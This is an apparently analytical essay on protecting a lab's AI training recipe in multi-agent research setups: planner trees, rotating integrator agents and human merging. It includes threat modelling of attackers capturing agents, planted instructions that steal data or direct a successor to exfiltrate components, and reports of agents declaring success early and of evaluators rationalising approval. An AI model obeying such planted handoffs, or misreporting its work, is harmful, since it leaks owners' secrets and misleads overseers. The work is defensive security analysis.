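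A hierarchy doesn't hide anything by itself. Parnas concluded that hierarchy and clean division into modules are independent properties, because each module in a program can depend only on those below it while its interfaces still reveal the important decisions. Similarly, a laboratory could put four sub-planners under a root planner and still send every setting up and down the tree.

A training recipe is also harder to divide than Parnas's program, whose sorting module worked the same way no matter how the storage module laid out the text. The data mixture affects the results even if an interface hides it from the optimisation sub-planner.

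### From equal agents to a tree

The best-documented tree of planners comes from Cursor, where the engineer Wilson Lin had agents build a web browser from scratch around the beginning of 2026. Lin wanted to see whether more agents could get more done. Nothing in the project was secret, so its history mainly shows which ways of dividing knowledge make a large team work well.

The first team had no hierarchy. Every agent looked in a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and updated the file. To prevent two agents from writing at once, each had to lock the file first, but agents often kept it locked too long or failed to unlock it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. The agents also tended to make small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts of the browser.

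Lin then introduced roles, which *Towards self-driving codebases* describes in more detail. A planner wrote a complete plan, an executor led the workers in carrying it out, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This worked better but was too rigid, because all the agents waited for the slowest worker and the plan couldn't adapt to new problems. So Lin dropped the planner and let the executor plan as it went.

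The executor was now a single orchestrator that explored the code, did research, planned, launched workers, checked on them, reviewed and edited their code, merged it and decided when the project was finished. It began to sleep at random, stopped launching workers, did their work itself and declared success too early. Lin concluded that it had too many roles at once. Even a laboratory with no secrets to protect may therefore have a good reason to break up the orchestrator's job.

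In the final design, a root planner is responsible for all of the user's instructions. It writes tasks but no code, and doesn't know which agents pick the tasks up. If part of the work can stand alone, the root starts a sub-planner that takes full charge of that part and can start sub-planners of its own. A worker takes one task, talks to no other agent while doing it, and writes one handoff at the end, which the software delivers to the planner that set the task.

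Lin had also tried an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of every change and merged it. It soon became a bottleneck for the hundreds of workers, so Lin removed it and let them merge their own changes into the shared repository.

These roles differed much more in what they had in their contexts than in what they could open:

| Role | Likely to be in its context | Could open |
|---|---|---|
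| Root planner | The overall goal, handoffs from its own tasks, any code it explored | The whole repository |
| Sub-planner | One part of the goal, handoffs from that part | The whole repository |
| Worker | One task and the code around it | The whole repository |
| Integrator (removed) | Every change | The whole repository |

If the browser had been a secret recipe, removing the integrator would have eliminated one agent that read everything, but each remaining agent had its own copy of the repository, so each had a permission exposure of 12/12. Lin also logged every message and command output so the sessions could be replayed, and a thief who stole that log would not have needed access to any agent.

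In their handoffs, workers reported finished work along with concerns, unexpected findings, departures from the plan and feedback. Lin describes this information as moving up to planners with an increasingly global view. It helps the planners do their job better, but it also makes the system best at passing up a worker's most surprising discovery, which a rival would probably value most. Lin didn't measure how much detail survived each step.

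Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, describes a live view of one of the trees. It had a root planner, eight other planners and 111 tasks in progress, all for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The root was responsible for only part of the browser, because Lin himself had split the browser into several streams of work and given each its own tree on its own machine. Each machine ran about 300 agents, with some 2,000 in total at the peak.

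The separation was incomplete in practice. One agent needed a JavaScript engine immediately and, as Lin recalled, knew other agents were still writing the browser's own, so it installed an existing one, QuickJS. Lin describes workers as unaware of the larger system, but an agent with a copy of all the code can easily find out what the others are doing.

### Planners that design the same thing twice

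Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) described a second project, in which an improved version of the system rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database engine. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor gave the old and new systems the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the new system's teams passed between 73% and 85% of a test suite they hadn't been told about, compared with 11% to 77% for the old system's teams. All of the new system's teams later reached 100%.

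Because planners in the old system knew too little about each other, two of them would sometimes design the same part of the database separately and in different ways, which Lin calls *split-brain design*. With Grok 4.5 as the model, the old team divided its code into 54 packages, three of them for handling SQL, the database query language. The new team settled on nine packages early and never added another.

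Cursor stopped the duplication by changing the planners' instructions. A planner must now make design decisions itself before delegating and ensure that no two branches below it decide the same question.

These two rules affect secrecy differently. To prevent duplication, the root needs only the questions each branch will answer. It can assign the learning-rate schedule to the optimisation branch without being told which schedule works best. But if the root makes the design decisions that affect several branches, it needs the answers too. In a training recipe, those answers are likely to include the dependencies that make the components work together.

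Cursor had a different problem, in which planners that knew about each other kept reversing each other's changes to the same files. It introduced shared design documents where agents record their decisions. Code that depends on a decision contains a compiler-checked reference to the document. If two planners contradict each other without knowing it, a reconciler merges their documents, and the result reaches the code through the references.

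This solution works very well for an ordinary database, but for a secret recipe it would put the most important decisions in a few documents that all the planners could read. A laboratory could give each branch only the documents it needs, but some contradictions would then go unnoticed unless the reconciler could read every document.

With Grok 4.5, the old run had more than 70,000 merge conflicts in the roughly two hours before Cursor paused it, and the new run had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The most contested file had 7,771 conflicts involving 1,173 agents in the old run and 47 conflicts in the new one. The new team made only about a seventieth as many commits (saved sets of changes) in the same time, so the drop in conflicts doesn't measure how much better the planners became at keeping workers apart. At that pace, the new team would have made about 2,000 commits in four hours, which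 means conflicts per commit fell by at least half. Most of the remaining improvement came from making fewer changes. Cursor also changed several other parts of the system, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the design documents.

The integrator also returned in a smaller form. Workers resolved conflicts badly and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, so a neutral agent now resolves conflicts for them. It needs to understand only the disputed changes. If a new instance handled each conflict, a laboratory could show it two components without showing it the other ten.

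The new system's *Field Guide* would be much harder to reconcile with secrecy. It is a shared folder where agents write down anything that surprised them and might help others. The software puts the guide's index into every agent's context when the agent starts, and the only restriction is a limit on the number of lines. In a training project, an agent might record that a certain schedule becomes unstable on difficult text, and all 12 workers would learn this when they start.

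Workers produced at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most. But when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, did the work, the project cost $1,339. The workers cost $411 of that, and the planners accounted for the other two thirds or so. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that using Opus 4.8 for everything cost $5,153, so a laboratory has a strong financial reason to build a tree of this kind.

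Lin attributes the imbalance to the fact that only a few moments in a large project need the best model, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions. An attacker would want to see those same moments, so the planners' small share of the tokens understates how much of the secret they hold. Cheap, weak workers are also a risk. In the office experiment with the stolen social security numbers, it was fairly easy to steal data from a system with a strong orchestrator and weak workers.

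### The arithmetic of summaries

Suppose all four sub-planners in the invented project run for four periods, and each summary carries a fraction *s* of every component. The root then holds the equivalent of 12*s* components. If *s* = 1, it has the full recipe, like an ordinary orchestrator. If *s* = 0.25, it has the equivalent of three components, no more than a sub-planner holds.

Each sub-planner has the same 3.94% chance of capture during the project as the single orchestrator had. If the captures are independent, the chance of capturing all four is

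0.0394⁴ ≈ 0.0000024,

or about 2.4 in a million. If one attack works on all of them, the chance is 3.9%, the same as for a single orchestrator. Even if only one successful attack in a thousand worked on all four, this alone would add a risk of about 39 in a million, 16 times the figure for independent captures.

The tree also makes smaller losses more likely. An attacker can now target four sub-planners in each of four periods, so the chance of capturing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The laboratory is accepting a larger risk of losing three components to reduce the risk of losing all 12, which is a bad trade if a competitor mainly wants the optimisation work.

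With *s* = 0.25, an attacker who captures both the root and one sub-planner gets three complete components and a quarter of the other nine, equivalent to 5.25 components. The chance of capturing the root and at least one sub-planner is about 0.6%.

If each layer of planners passes on a quarter of what it receives, adding another layer would leave the root, now two summaries away from the workers, with only 1/16 of each component, or three quarters of one component altogether. This calculation assumes that every part of a component shrinks at the same rate, and there is no reason to expect that.

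He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimated how many findings reach the top of such a tree. In He's model, an agent that receives *b* findings passes on each one with probability *Cb*^(−*δ*). The number that survive *k* levels, starting from *N* findings, is then

*Y* = *C*ᵏ *μ*ᵏ⁻¹ *N*^(1−*δ*),

where *μ* is the chance that an agent correctly understands the instructions from the level above. He estimated *C* at 0.571 from how often research agents mentioned a search result in their next turn when the search had returned only one. An analysis of 1,012 records of multi-agent projects gave *μ* = 0.939, meaning that about one set of instructions in sixteen went wrong. Each additional level therefore multiplies the yield by 0.571 × 0.939, or about 0.536. A team with two levels delivers 53.6% as many findings as a single agent, one with three levels 28.7%, and one with four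 15.4%.

The losses in He's figures may do little to protect secrecy, because agents usually try to pass on what matters. The model also assumes that a finding either survives whole or disappears. If summaries work like that, *s* = 0.25 means that the root has three complete components and nothing about the other nine, which would be much more useful to a thief than a vague quarter of each. He also counted a search result as lost when the agent had no use for it, so a good summary may lose less than these figures suggest.

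In He's model, extra levels help because the root planner reads a few summaries instead of every finding, so it takes in fewer possible mistakes. This matters because the root's context lasts for the whole task and mistakes in it are hard to remove. The root should also take in fewer instructions planted by an attacker, if the sub-planners don't repeat them. But summaries lose some findings, and He concludes that two or three levels are best for tasks of ordinary size. Real projects usually have fewer levels. Only 7.8% of 7,244 coding sessions started a sub-agent, and none had a level below that.

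### Short summaries that carry the secret

The fraction *s* is misleading because it counts every part of a component as equally valuable. If the data sub-planner summarizes 20,000 lines of code in one sentence, *s* is almost zero when measured by length, but that sentence may reveal most of the secret, as the name of Co-Scientist's leukaemia compound would have.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures how much a short note can help an agent. Liu built 56 small puzzle worlds with hidden rules. In one, an agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials and that one button starts a timer. The model used to check the puzzles reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without help and in 95.8% with a note of at most 300 characters from the designer.

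Liu chose worlds whose rules would fit into such a note. Many training methods wouldn't fit, but some might. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code".

A laboratory could get a better estimate by weighting the components by value. Suppose four of the 12 are compact ideas that together carry 70% of the recipe's value, and the root's summaries reveal them completely. The other eight are long pipelines, and the summaries reveal a tenth of each. If all components count equally, the root's exposure is 4.8/12, or 40%. Weighted by value, with these invented weights, it is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73%.

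One way to protect the recipe is to make the summaries vaguer, much as a company might sanitise reports between human teams, but this may make the next agent more likely to fail. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) defines a *handoff tax*, roughly the extra failures caused by starting an agent from a summary instead of the full material, after allowing for the difference in length. The paper assumes that the tax never rises as summaries get longer, provided the longer ones contain everything in the shorter ones. Under that assumption, cutting useful details from a summary cannot lower the tax and may raise it.

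Vague summaries are especially likely to hide problems that no single area can explain. Liu also had chains of eight agents tackle the same puzzle, each reading only the previous agent's 300-character note. Agents usually left out clues that made no sense to them, so later agents couldn't combine those clues with their own. On the puzzles where the two strongest models lost most, most of their loss came from writing each note from an earlier note. Notes of the same length did far better when the writers could read the complete record.

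Liu's agents worked one after another, while planners in a tree pass summaries between levels, but the difficulty seems much the same. In the earlier conflict between difficult text and a high starting learning rate, the data sub-planner would see only the text and the optimisation sub-planner only the rate. Neither fact is alarming on its own, so both sub-planners would report no problems, and the root planner would have no reason to connect the text with the rate when training becomes unstable.

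With one layer of sub-planners, each sub-planner can write its summary from the full handoffs in its area. Planners in a second layer would have to summarise those summaries or go back to the original handoffs. Reading the originals would show them much of the information that the layering was meant to keep from them. I think a laboratory should be reluctant to go beyond a root and one layer, for both secrecy and performance.

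### When another layer helps

Optimising GPU kernels is a good use for a tree of agents. Kernels are small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips, so a faster one can be a valuable secret. In *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, Lin, Modi and colleagues describe a planner that distributed 235 kernel problems among workers and moved effort between them according to how fast their kernels ran. The system averaged a 38% improvement over code that a single agent had optimised. An automatic test measured each kernel and rejected results faster than the hardware could achieve, which helped catch cheating.

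A planner could do that job with little more than 235 numbers. It wouldn't need information about how any kernel worked, and a sub-planner for one group of kernels wouldn't need information about the others. But the numbers don't measure how much each kernel matters to the whole model. One new kernel was 84% faster than a version written by human experts, but installing it in a complete system shortened the wait for the first word of an answer by only 3%, because the calculation was a small part of that stage. The root would need a breakdown of the model's time by calculation, which would be useful to a rival but much less useful than the code. Lin and colleagues also point out that tuning kernels one by one misses improvements possible only across the whole system.

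At the other extreme, the areas of a recipe constantly affect one another. The optimisation sub-planner asks for the data mixture to explain a failed run, and later for the architecture. After a few months each sub-planner knows most of the recipe, even though nobody intended to create a full holder. Periodically starting fresh with new sub-planners might slow this down, but they would ask the same questions if the dependencies remained.

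The risk rises quickly as the sub-planners read more. In the table, all four run for four periods, captures are independent, and the root doesn't hold the full recipe.

| What each sub-planner reads | Exposure | Chance of losing the full recipe through the sub-planners |
|---|---|---|
| Its own area | 3/12 | 2.4 in a million |
| Its own area and one other | 6/12 | 0.6% |
| Every area | 12/12 | 15% |

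The middle row assumes that the data and optimisation sub-planners share everything with each other, and that the architecture and post-training sub-planners do too. An attacker then needs only one sub-planner from each pair. The chance of getting at least one from a given pair is 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%, so the chance of getting one from both is 7.7% squared, or 0.6%, still much lower than the 3.9% for a single orchestrator. If every sub-planner needs to read every area, the tree is nearly four times as risky as the single orchestrator.

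The software can also give several agents the whole recipe when the research doesn't require it. In *HyMem* (2026), a planner can start a separate branch to think about one problem, but the branch inherits the planner's full context and memory. If the planner knew the whole recipe, every such branch would know it too. *EffGen* (2026) has an option that lets sub-agents write to a memory their parent and siblings can read. In either system, most agents might be able to see the same information even if a diagram shows them arranged in a tree.

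A laboratory that wants the low figure in the first row therefore has to restrict each branch's files, memory and logs as well as its instructions. It should also record every request for information from another area. If the optimisation sub-planner needs the data mixture once, a temporary worker can read it instead, as with the manager that saw only scores. If it needs the mixture every week, the laboratory has probably drawn the boundary in the wrong place and would do better to combine the two areas under one sub-planner with an exposure of 6/12. If the other areas turn out to depend on each other just as much, a single orchestrator would be easier to guard than a root and four sub-planners that all have the recipe.

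## Replacing the integrator at intervals

An integrator, the agent that merges results, learns more the longer it works, because each new problem gives it a reason to read another component. A laboratory could interrupt this by replacing the integrator with a new instance at fixed intervals. The new instance starts with an empty context, so it knows only what the laboratory passes on. If the laboratory passes on everything, rotation does little to protect the recipe.

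### Three kinds of rotation

Under *full inheritance*, the new integrator gets everything its predecessor had, including the finished components, the workers' handoffs and the record of failed attempts. Under *summary inheritance*, it gets a short account of the earlier work and reads in full only the handoffs that arrive during its own period. Under *single-area rotation*, each integrator handles one area, such as data, and never sees the others.

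In every case the old integrator, or the software around it, has to leave a handoff that lets the work continue. Anthropic, which has used fresh agents in long coding projects, says the essentials are the previous agent's state and the next steps. How much of a recipe the handoff reveals depends on the design.

With full inheritance, the handoff can be little more than a list of files, with notes on which components are final, which training runs are still going and what to try next. The successor opens the files when it needs details. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend passing on a file's location instead of retelling its contents, so that each model reads the original. This is good for accuracy, but it also gives every successor permission to read everything finished so far.

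A summary has to include more, because the successor can't look anything up. An integrator taking over optimisation needs to know how the finished areas constrain its work, for example that the text is difficult and a high starting rate is risky. It also needs the open questions and a list of failed attempts, or it may spend a week repeating one of those attempts. All three kinds of information reveal something about the earlier components.

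Under single-area rotation, the handoff contains no findings. The optimisation integrator gets a label for the sealed data mixture, the form its schedule must take, a computing budget and a test the schedule must pass. Anthropic used a similar agreement in one of its coding systems. Before each stretch of work, the agent that wrote the code and the agent that tested it agreed in writing on what would count as done. For one part of a game-making program, the agreement listed 27 criteria. In a secret project, this design also needs a merging program like the one described earlier, because no integrator has all the parts.

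### What rotation does to the risk

Suppose the 12-component project finishes one area in each of its four periods, and the laboratory ends and erases the integrator after each period. With full inheritance, the four integrators end with 3, 6, 9 and 12 components. An attacker who captures the first gets three components and then loses access. An attacker gets the full recipe only by capturing the fourth, so the chance of losing the full recipe falls from about 3.9% to 1%.

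Research is seldom this orderly. If the project revisits all four areas in every period, each integrator, including the first, reads some version of all 12 components. An attacker who captures any of the four integrators then gets a full recipe, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, the same as without rotation. Replacing the integrator ten times as often wouldn't help either if the risk depends only on time, because some instance would still hold the whole recipe at every moment. Rotation may still reduce the loss if the attacker captures an early version that is worth less than the final one.

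| Design | Components held by the four integrators | Chance of losing the full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent integrator | 12 | 3.9% |
| Full inheritance, one area per period | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 1% |
| Full inheritance, all areas every period | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 3.9% |
| Summaries that carry a quarter of each component | 3, 3.75, 4.5, 5.25 | 1 in 100 million |
| Single area | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 in 100 million |

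Both versions of full inheritance have a peak exposure of 12/12. When the areas come one after another, rotation lowers the risk only because an early break-in no longer gives access to the later components.

In the last two rows, an attacker has to capture all four integrators, each during its own period. The probability of this is 0.01⁴ if the captures are independent. The figure for summaries assumes that each integrator passes on its predecessors' summaries unchanged. As in the tree of planners, a summary that names a compact idea could reveal far more than a quarter of its value.

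Single-area rotation lowers the chance of capture compared with the tree of planners. The four sub-planners in the tree all ran for the whole project, which gave an attacker a 15% chance of capturing at least one. With rotation, only one integrator exists at a time, and the chance is 3.9%. However, the project takes longer because the laboratory can't work on the four areas at once.

### Why stolen research stays useful

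Cryptographers get much more out of regular replacement. Shamir's scheme splits a secret into shares that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined, but a thief could steal one share this year and another the next. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) divides time into periods. At the start of each period, the holders replace their shares with new ones, without changing the secret, and erase the old ones. If a secret has to last five years, weekly renewal gives a thief one week to collect enough shares instead of five years.

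The earlier example, with the secret 5 and the line *y* = 5 + 3*x* (modulo 7), shows how this works. The three holders had the shares 1, 4 and 0. To renew them, they add the values of a random line that equals zero at *x* = 0, say 2*x*. The first holder adds 2, the second 4 and the third 6, which gives 3, 1 and 6 modulo 7. These lie on the line

*y* = 5 + 5*x* (modulo 7),

so the secret is still 5. But a thief who combines the first holder's old share, 1, with the second holder's new share, also 1, gets a flat line and the wrong secret, 1. In the actual protocol, every holder contributes a random line or curve of its own, so no single holder knows the total.

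Renewal works only because a share is useless by itself. A stolen learning-rate schedule still trains a model just as well a month later. Herzberg and colleagues renew the shares because owners can't simply replace some secrets, including trade secrets such as Coca-Cola's formula. A laboratory could make a stolen schedule out of date by discovering a better one, but that takes more research, and the thief would still have a good schedule. The laboratory can renew passwords, encryption keys and the integrator itself on a timetable.

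Another weakness is that replacing a captured integrator may not end the attacker's control. Herzberg and colleagues assume that administrators can remove an intruder by rebooting the server, and they give honest servers a way to check the shares they receive. An integrator's handoff is ordinary text, which nobody can check as reliably. A captured integrator could use it to tell its successor to send every new component to an outside address. If that always worked, capturing any one of the four integrators would give the attacker all 12 components, and the 1% for full inheritance would rise back to 3.9%. If it worked half the time at each changeover, the figure would be about 1.9%.

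Herzberg and colleagues also count a server that an attacker controls during a renewal as captured in both the old period and the new one. A laboratory should apply the same rule if it keeps an old integrator running for a few hours to answer its successor's questions.

### Rotating people and rotating instances

Security departments have long rotated people, but for a different purpose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend mandatory vacations and duty rotations for staff with high privileges at the fourth of their five security levels, because irregularities tend to surface when the usual person is away and because nobody has unsupervised access for long. For example, a researcher who has been secretly copying files might have to explain an odd nightly job to whoever takes over.

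People who rotate out of a post still know its secrets, so each rotation adds to the number of people who know them. At their highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore want staff in the most sensitive compartments to work in only one of them. They want transfers to be rare and to require a formal review, sometimes with a cooling-off period.

Some of the benefit of catching misuse may carry over to AI. A new integrator that reads its predecessor's record might notice messages to an address that no task mentioned. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, and that a separate evaluator helps. But the evaluator was also a language model and tended to grade other models' work generously. In early runs it found real faults, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. It needed several rounds of tuning before it graded sensibly.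 Those tests concerned software quality, so they are only indirect evidence of how well an agent can notice theft.

A successor can look for misuse by the old integrator only if the laboratory keeps a record of what the old integrator did, and a complete record would contain the components it read. The laboratory could instead show the successor which files the old integrator opened and where it sent messages, without the contents. That would probably reveal a crude theft, but not a setting hidden in an ordinary-looking report.

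### What remains after an instance ends

Unlike a person, an AI instance takes no memories with it when it is replaced. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so once the context is gone, the next instance starts from the same point as the first. But agent software often keeps what an instance has read.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for long-running agents. The service stores every event of a session in an append-only log outside the software that runs the agent. If that software crashes, a replacement opens the log and resumes from the last event. This makes the service reliable, but it also means that when an agent is ended, its successor can still read everything in the log. Anthropic kept the full log partly because it is hard to know which details an agent will need later, and permanently discarding them can cause failures.

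Agents' notes can survive in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory creates a permanent version, so an integrator that deletes a schedule from its notes leaves it in the previous version. The laboratory can still remove the schedule, but someone has to remember to do so at every changeover. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that developers can redact content from the history, and Anthropic's *Memory Stores* says that deleting a whole store makes all its memories and versions impossible to retrieve.

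A newer feature could undo the separation between areas. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced *dreaming*, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns that no single agent could see, and updates the memory that later agents use. In a project with single-area rotation, this process could read all four integrators' sessions and become an unplanned full holder. It might also add a useful finding about the data to the optimisation integrator's notes. Developers can choose to review its changes before they take effect, but the process will already have read the sessions.

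Service providers keep copies as well. According to OpenAI's API documentation, logs for detecting abuse last up to 30 days by default, an agent's stored state lasts until the customer deletes it, and cached calculations on the chips can last up to 24 hours. Approved customers can have their data excluded from the logs, but that doesn't remove an agent's stored state. If each integrator in the invented project worked for a week, a 30-day log would still include everything the first had read when the fourth finished. The log would then contain the complete recipe, although each integrator had seen only three components.

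These terms apply to outside customers, and a laboratory can set other rules for its own research agents, but it would have the same reason to keep records. In August 2026 Anthropic defended a 30-day log for its most capable models as essential for catching attacks that span several requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was testing an alternative in which software looks for patterns of misuse across conversations and sends the company only a narrow warning signal, while the customer keeps either the data or the keys to it. Anthropic later announced a system that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Both systems keep the records away from the AI company without eliminating them.

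Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend copies that expire automatically, for instance at the end of a project, so that security doesn't depend on anyone deleting them. At the same level, they also recommend keeping security logs and important configuration records on media that nobody can overwrite or erase, so that an intruder can't remove the evidence. A configuration record may contain the same settings that the laboratory wants to expire. The laboratory could satisfy both aims by encrypting each integrator's records with a separate key, writing only the encrypted version to the permanent medium, and destroying the key once the period for investigating misuse is over.

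Even after an integrator is replaced, a secret could survive in the next model. The integrator's transcripts show how to run a research project, so they could be tempting training material, and training on them could give the recipe to every instance of the new model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want a review before anyone trains a model on documents that contain sensitive insights, and would confine such a model to the same security boundary. They recommend this at their second level, far below the level at which they recommend expiring copies.

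### More instances and shared weaknesses

An attacker's chance of capturing at least one integrator depends more on how many run at once and for how long than on the total number of instances. Under rotation, four integrators that each run for one period are exposed for the same total time as one that runs for four periods, so the chance is 3.9% either way.

The objection is more serious if starting an instance has a risk of its own. A new integrator reads a handoff and a set of instructions, and an attacker may have tampered with either. Suppose this adds a 0.1% chance of capture at every start, and an impatient laboratory uses 40 integrators in a project that revisits all areas. The chance of losing the full recipe is then

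1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7%, about twice the risk of keeping one integrator throughout.

The larger problem is that the instances resemble one another. They have the same weights, so a planted instruction that fools the first integrator has a good chance of fooling the second. Models choose their words partly at random, so success isn't certain, but an attacker with access to the same model can test different wordings in private until one works nearly every time. The integrators probably also run in the same software, under the same administrators. Replacing a compromised integrator therefore removes the intruder without fixing the weakness that let them in.

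Suppose that the attacker has a 1% chance in each period of discovering a method that works on the current integrator and all later ones. With full inheritance, a discovery in any period leads to all 12 components, so the attacker's chance of obtaining them is 3.9%, the same as with a permanent integrator. With single-area rotation, the attacker has to make the discovery in the first period, because the laboratory erases the data integrator after that. The chance is then 1%, which is a million times the figure for independent captures but about a quarter of the figure for a permanent integrator. This reduction comes from erasure, and a 30-day log would remove it.

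A laboratory could use a different model for each integrator. In the office experiment described earlier, attacks that stole data from GPT-4.1 mini every few questions never worked on Claude Sonnet 4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose something similar for suppliers at their highest level. The most sensitive compartments would use different vendors, manufacturers and cloud accounts, so that one compromised supplier is less likely to expose several compartments. Their proposal covers equipment and services, so the idea that different models would help in the same way is only an inference.

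If so, the benefit would depend on the kind of rotation. Under single-area rotation, an attacker has to fool all four models to get the full recipe. With full inheritance and every area revisited, fooling any one of them is enough, so the weakest model largely determines the risk. If three models each had a 0.5% chance of capture and the fourth had 5%, the chance of losing the full recipe would be about 6.4%, higher than if one model with a 1% chance were used throughout.

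The laboratory would also need a source for the other models. Using a competitor's hosted model would mean sending the competitor the secrets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out outside AI coding assistants for sensitive work from their fourth level on. The laboratory could instead run a downloadable model on its own servers or bring back one of its older models. Either might be a worse integrator, and an older model from the same company may share many of the new one's weaknesses. None of these choices would protect against the use of a stolen administrator password.

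### What each change loses

Developers once had a good reason to replace agents even when nothing was secret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context. Anthropic found that summarising the earlier conversation and letting the same agent continue wasn't enough. Handing the work to a fresh agent with structured notes solved the problem, but it used more tokens, added delays and made the software more complicated. With Claude Opus 4.5 the early finishes largely disappeared, and Anthropic stopped replacing the agent. A laboratory with current models therefore can't count on rotation to improve the research, and secrecy may be the only reason to accept these drawbacks.

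Replacing the integrator can set the work back considerably. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that gave planning, execution and review to separate agents, which lost context at every handoff and used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The UT Austin slides suggest that an agent summarising a summary first drops links to sources, qualifiers and open questions. This is an illustration rather than a measured result, but it fits Liu's finding that agents leave out clues they can't yet explain. For example, a first integrator might write that a data mixture was unstable in two runs out of five, both with a high starting rate, and by the third retelling this could easily become "the mixture works".

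The laboratory can reduce the damage by keeping each integrator's own summary and passing it on unchanged, so that the fourth integrator reads three first-hand accounts. It can also replace integrators at the end of an area, when the workers' handoffs and the test results contain most of what matters. In the middle of an experiment, much of the reasoning behind it may exist only in the integrator's context. Lin's browser agents frequently rewrote their notes instead of adding to them, but a change of agent put less at risk because the whole repository remained open to them. Successors under single-area rotation don't have that access.

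Careful timing doesn't help when an old area turns out to be unfinished. If the full training run becomes unstable on its ninth day because the data mixture conflicts with the schedule, the integrators that understood them will already have been replaced. The laboratory would have to open the sealed store and let a new instance read both areas. That instance would then hold six components, twice as many as any integrator held during the project.

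## People as the integrators

A failed training run may require somebody to read several areas of a recipe together, even if the laboratory uses merging software, a tree of planners or a series of temporary integrators. That reader could be a human researcher, who would read the agents' handoffs, work out how the components fit together and order the next round, while each agent kept to its own part.

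Each instance would then have only a fraction of the recipe. But people read slowly, and the researcher would know the whole recipe and could take a job with a rival.

### Merging, approving and being briefed

A person can be in charge of a team of agents in several ways, but only one of those ways keeps the recipe from the agents.

Under *human merging*, a researcher does the orchestrator's work. In the 12-component project, four agents might each handle one area, with no access to the others' files. The researcher reads all their reports, sees that the high starting learning rate doesn't suit the difficult text, and, without saying why, tells the optimisation agent to try a lower one.

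Under *human approval*, an orchestrator reads all the handoffs and prepares the merged training instructions. The researcher checks them and approves the run. Under *human briefing*, the orchestrator also decides what to run, and the researcher gets a page or two about what the team has found and what it will do next.

| Arrangement | Most that any instance holds | What the person holds |
|---|---|---|
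| Human merging | 3/12 | 12/12 |
| Human approval | 12/12 | Up to 12/12, depending on how closely they check |
| Human briefing | 12/12 | Whatever the summary reveals |

With approval or briefing, an attacker who captures the orchestrator still gets the full recipe, as they would with no person involved. The person may prevent other harms, such as by refusing a wasteful run or noticing a request to send settings to an outside address. But a careful reviewer becomes a second holder of the full recipe. If the orchestrator and the reviewer each have a 1% chance per period of leaking it, the chance of losing the recipe over four periods rises from 3.9% to 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%.

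The same calculation is the best reason to consider having a person merge the parts. In many laboratories, the researcher who ordered the project will learn the whole recipe anyway, so making that researcher the integrator leaves one fewer party with all of it.

It is also easy to undo by accident. A researcher in a hurry might paste the four reports into an AI assistant and ask it to write the training instructions, which would give the assistant all 12 components. An agent running under the researcher's own account may be able to open everything the researcher can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which an internal coding assistant with broad access shows compartmented information to staff who aren't authorised to see it.

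Following ordinary advice on working with agents makes such accidents more likely. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends working in public and giving agents broad context, the opposite of need-to-know, because an agent can use only what people have written down and let it read. For example, an agent that can read another team's product plans can recommend designs that worked there. Anthropic does set security boundaries, but it prefers a few large ones to separate decisions about each document, which confuse both people and agents. A laboratory that wanted people to do the merging could follow that part of the advice by putting firm boundaries around the four areas instead of setting permissions file by file.

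### How much a person can read

A researcher can merge the agents' work only if they can keep up with it. The best evidence comes from software, where programmers submit sets of changes, called *pull requests*, that somebody can review before they go into the project.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote in popular software projects. Its counts imply that about 61% had no recorded review. Other agents were the only reviewers of 7,625, and people took part in reviewing 5,350, or about 16% of the total. More than a quarter of the people's comments steered the agent instead of assessing its work. Some maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment, so the share that people checked is probably higher than 16%.

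People seem to choose which of an agent's changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in projects that sometimes merge without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Review of agents' work was becoming more common. Skipping only the low-risk changes is harder with a training recipe, where a setting that looks harmless may conflict with something in another area.

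Agents' work can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code written by people. This difference is modest, and the amount of code probably matters more. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, found that once agents made writing code very fast, reviewing and integrating it became the team's bottleneck. Some teams at Anthropic limit how much agents do each day so people can keep up with the reviews.

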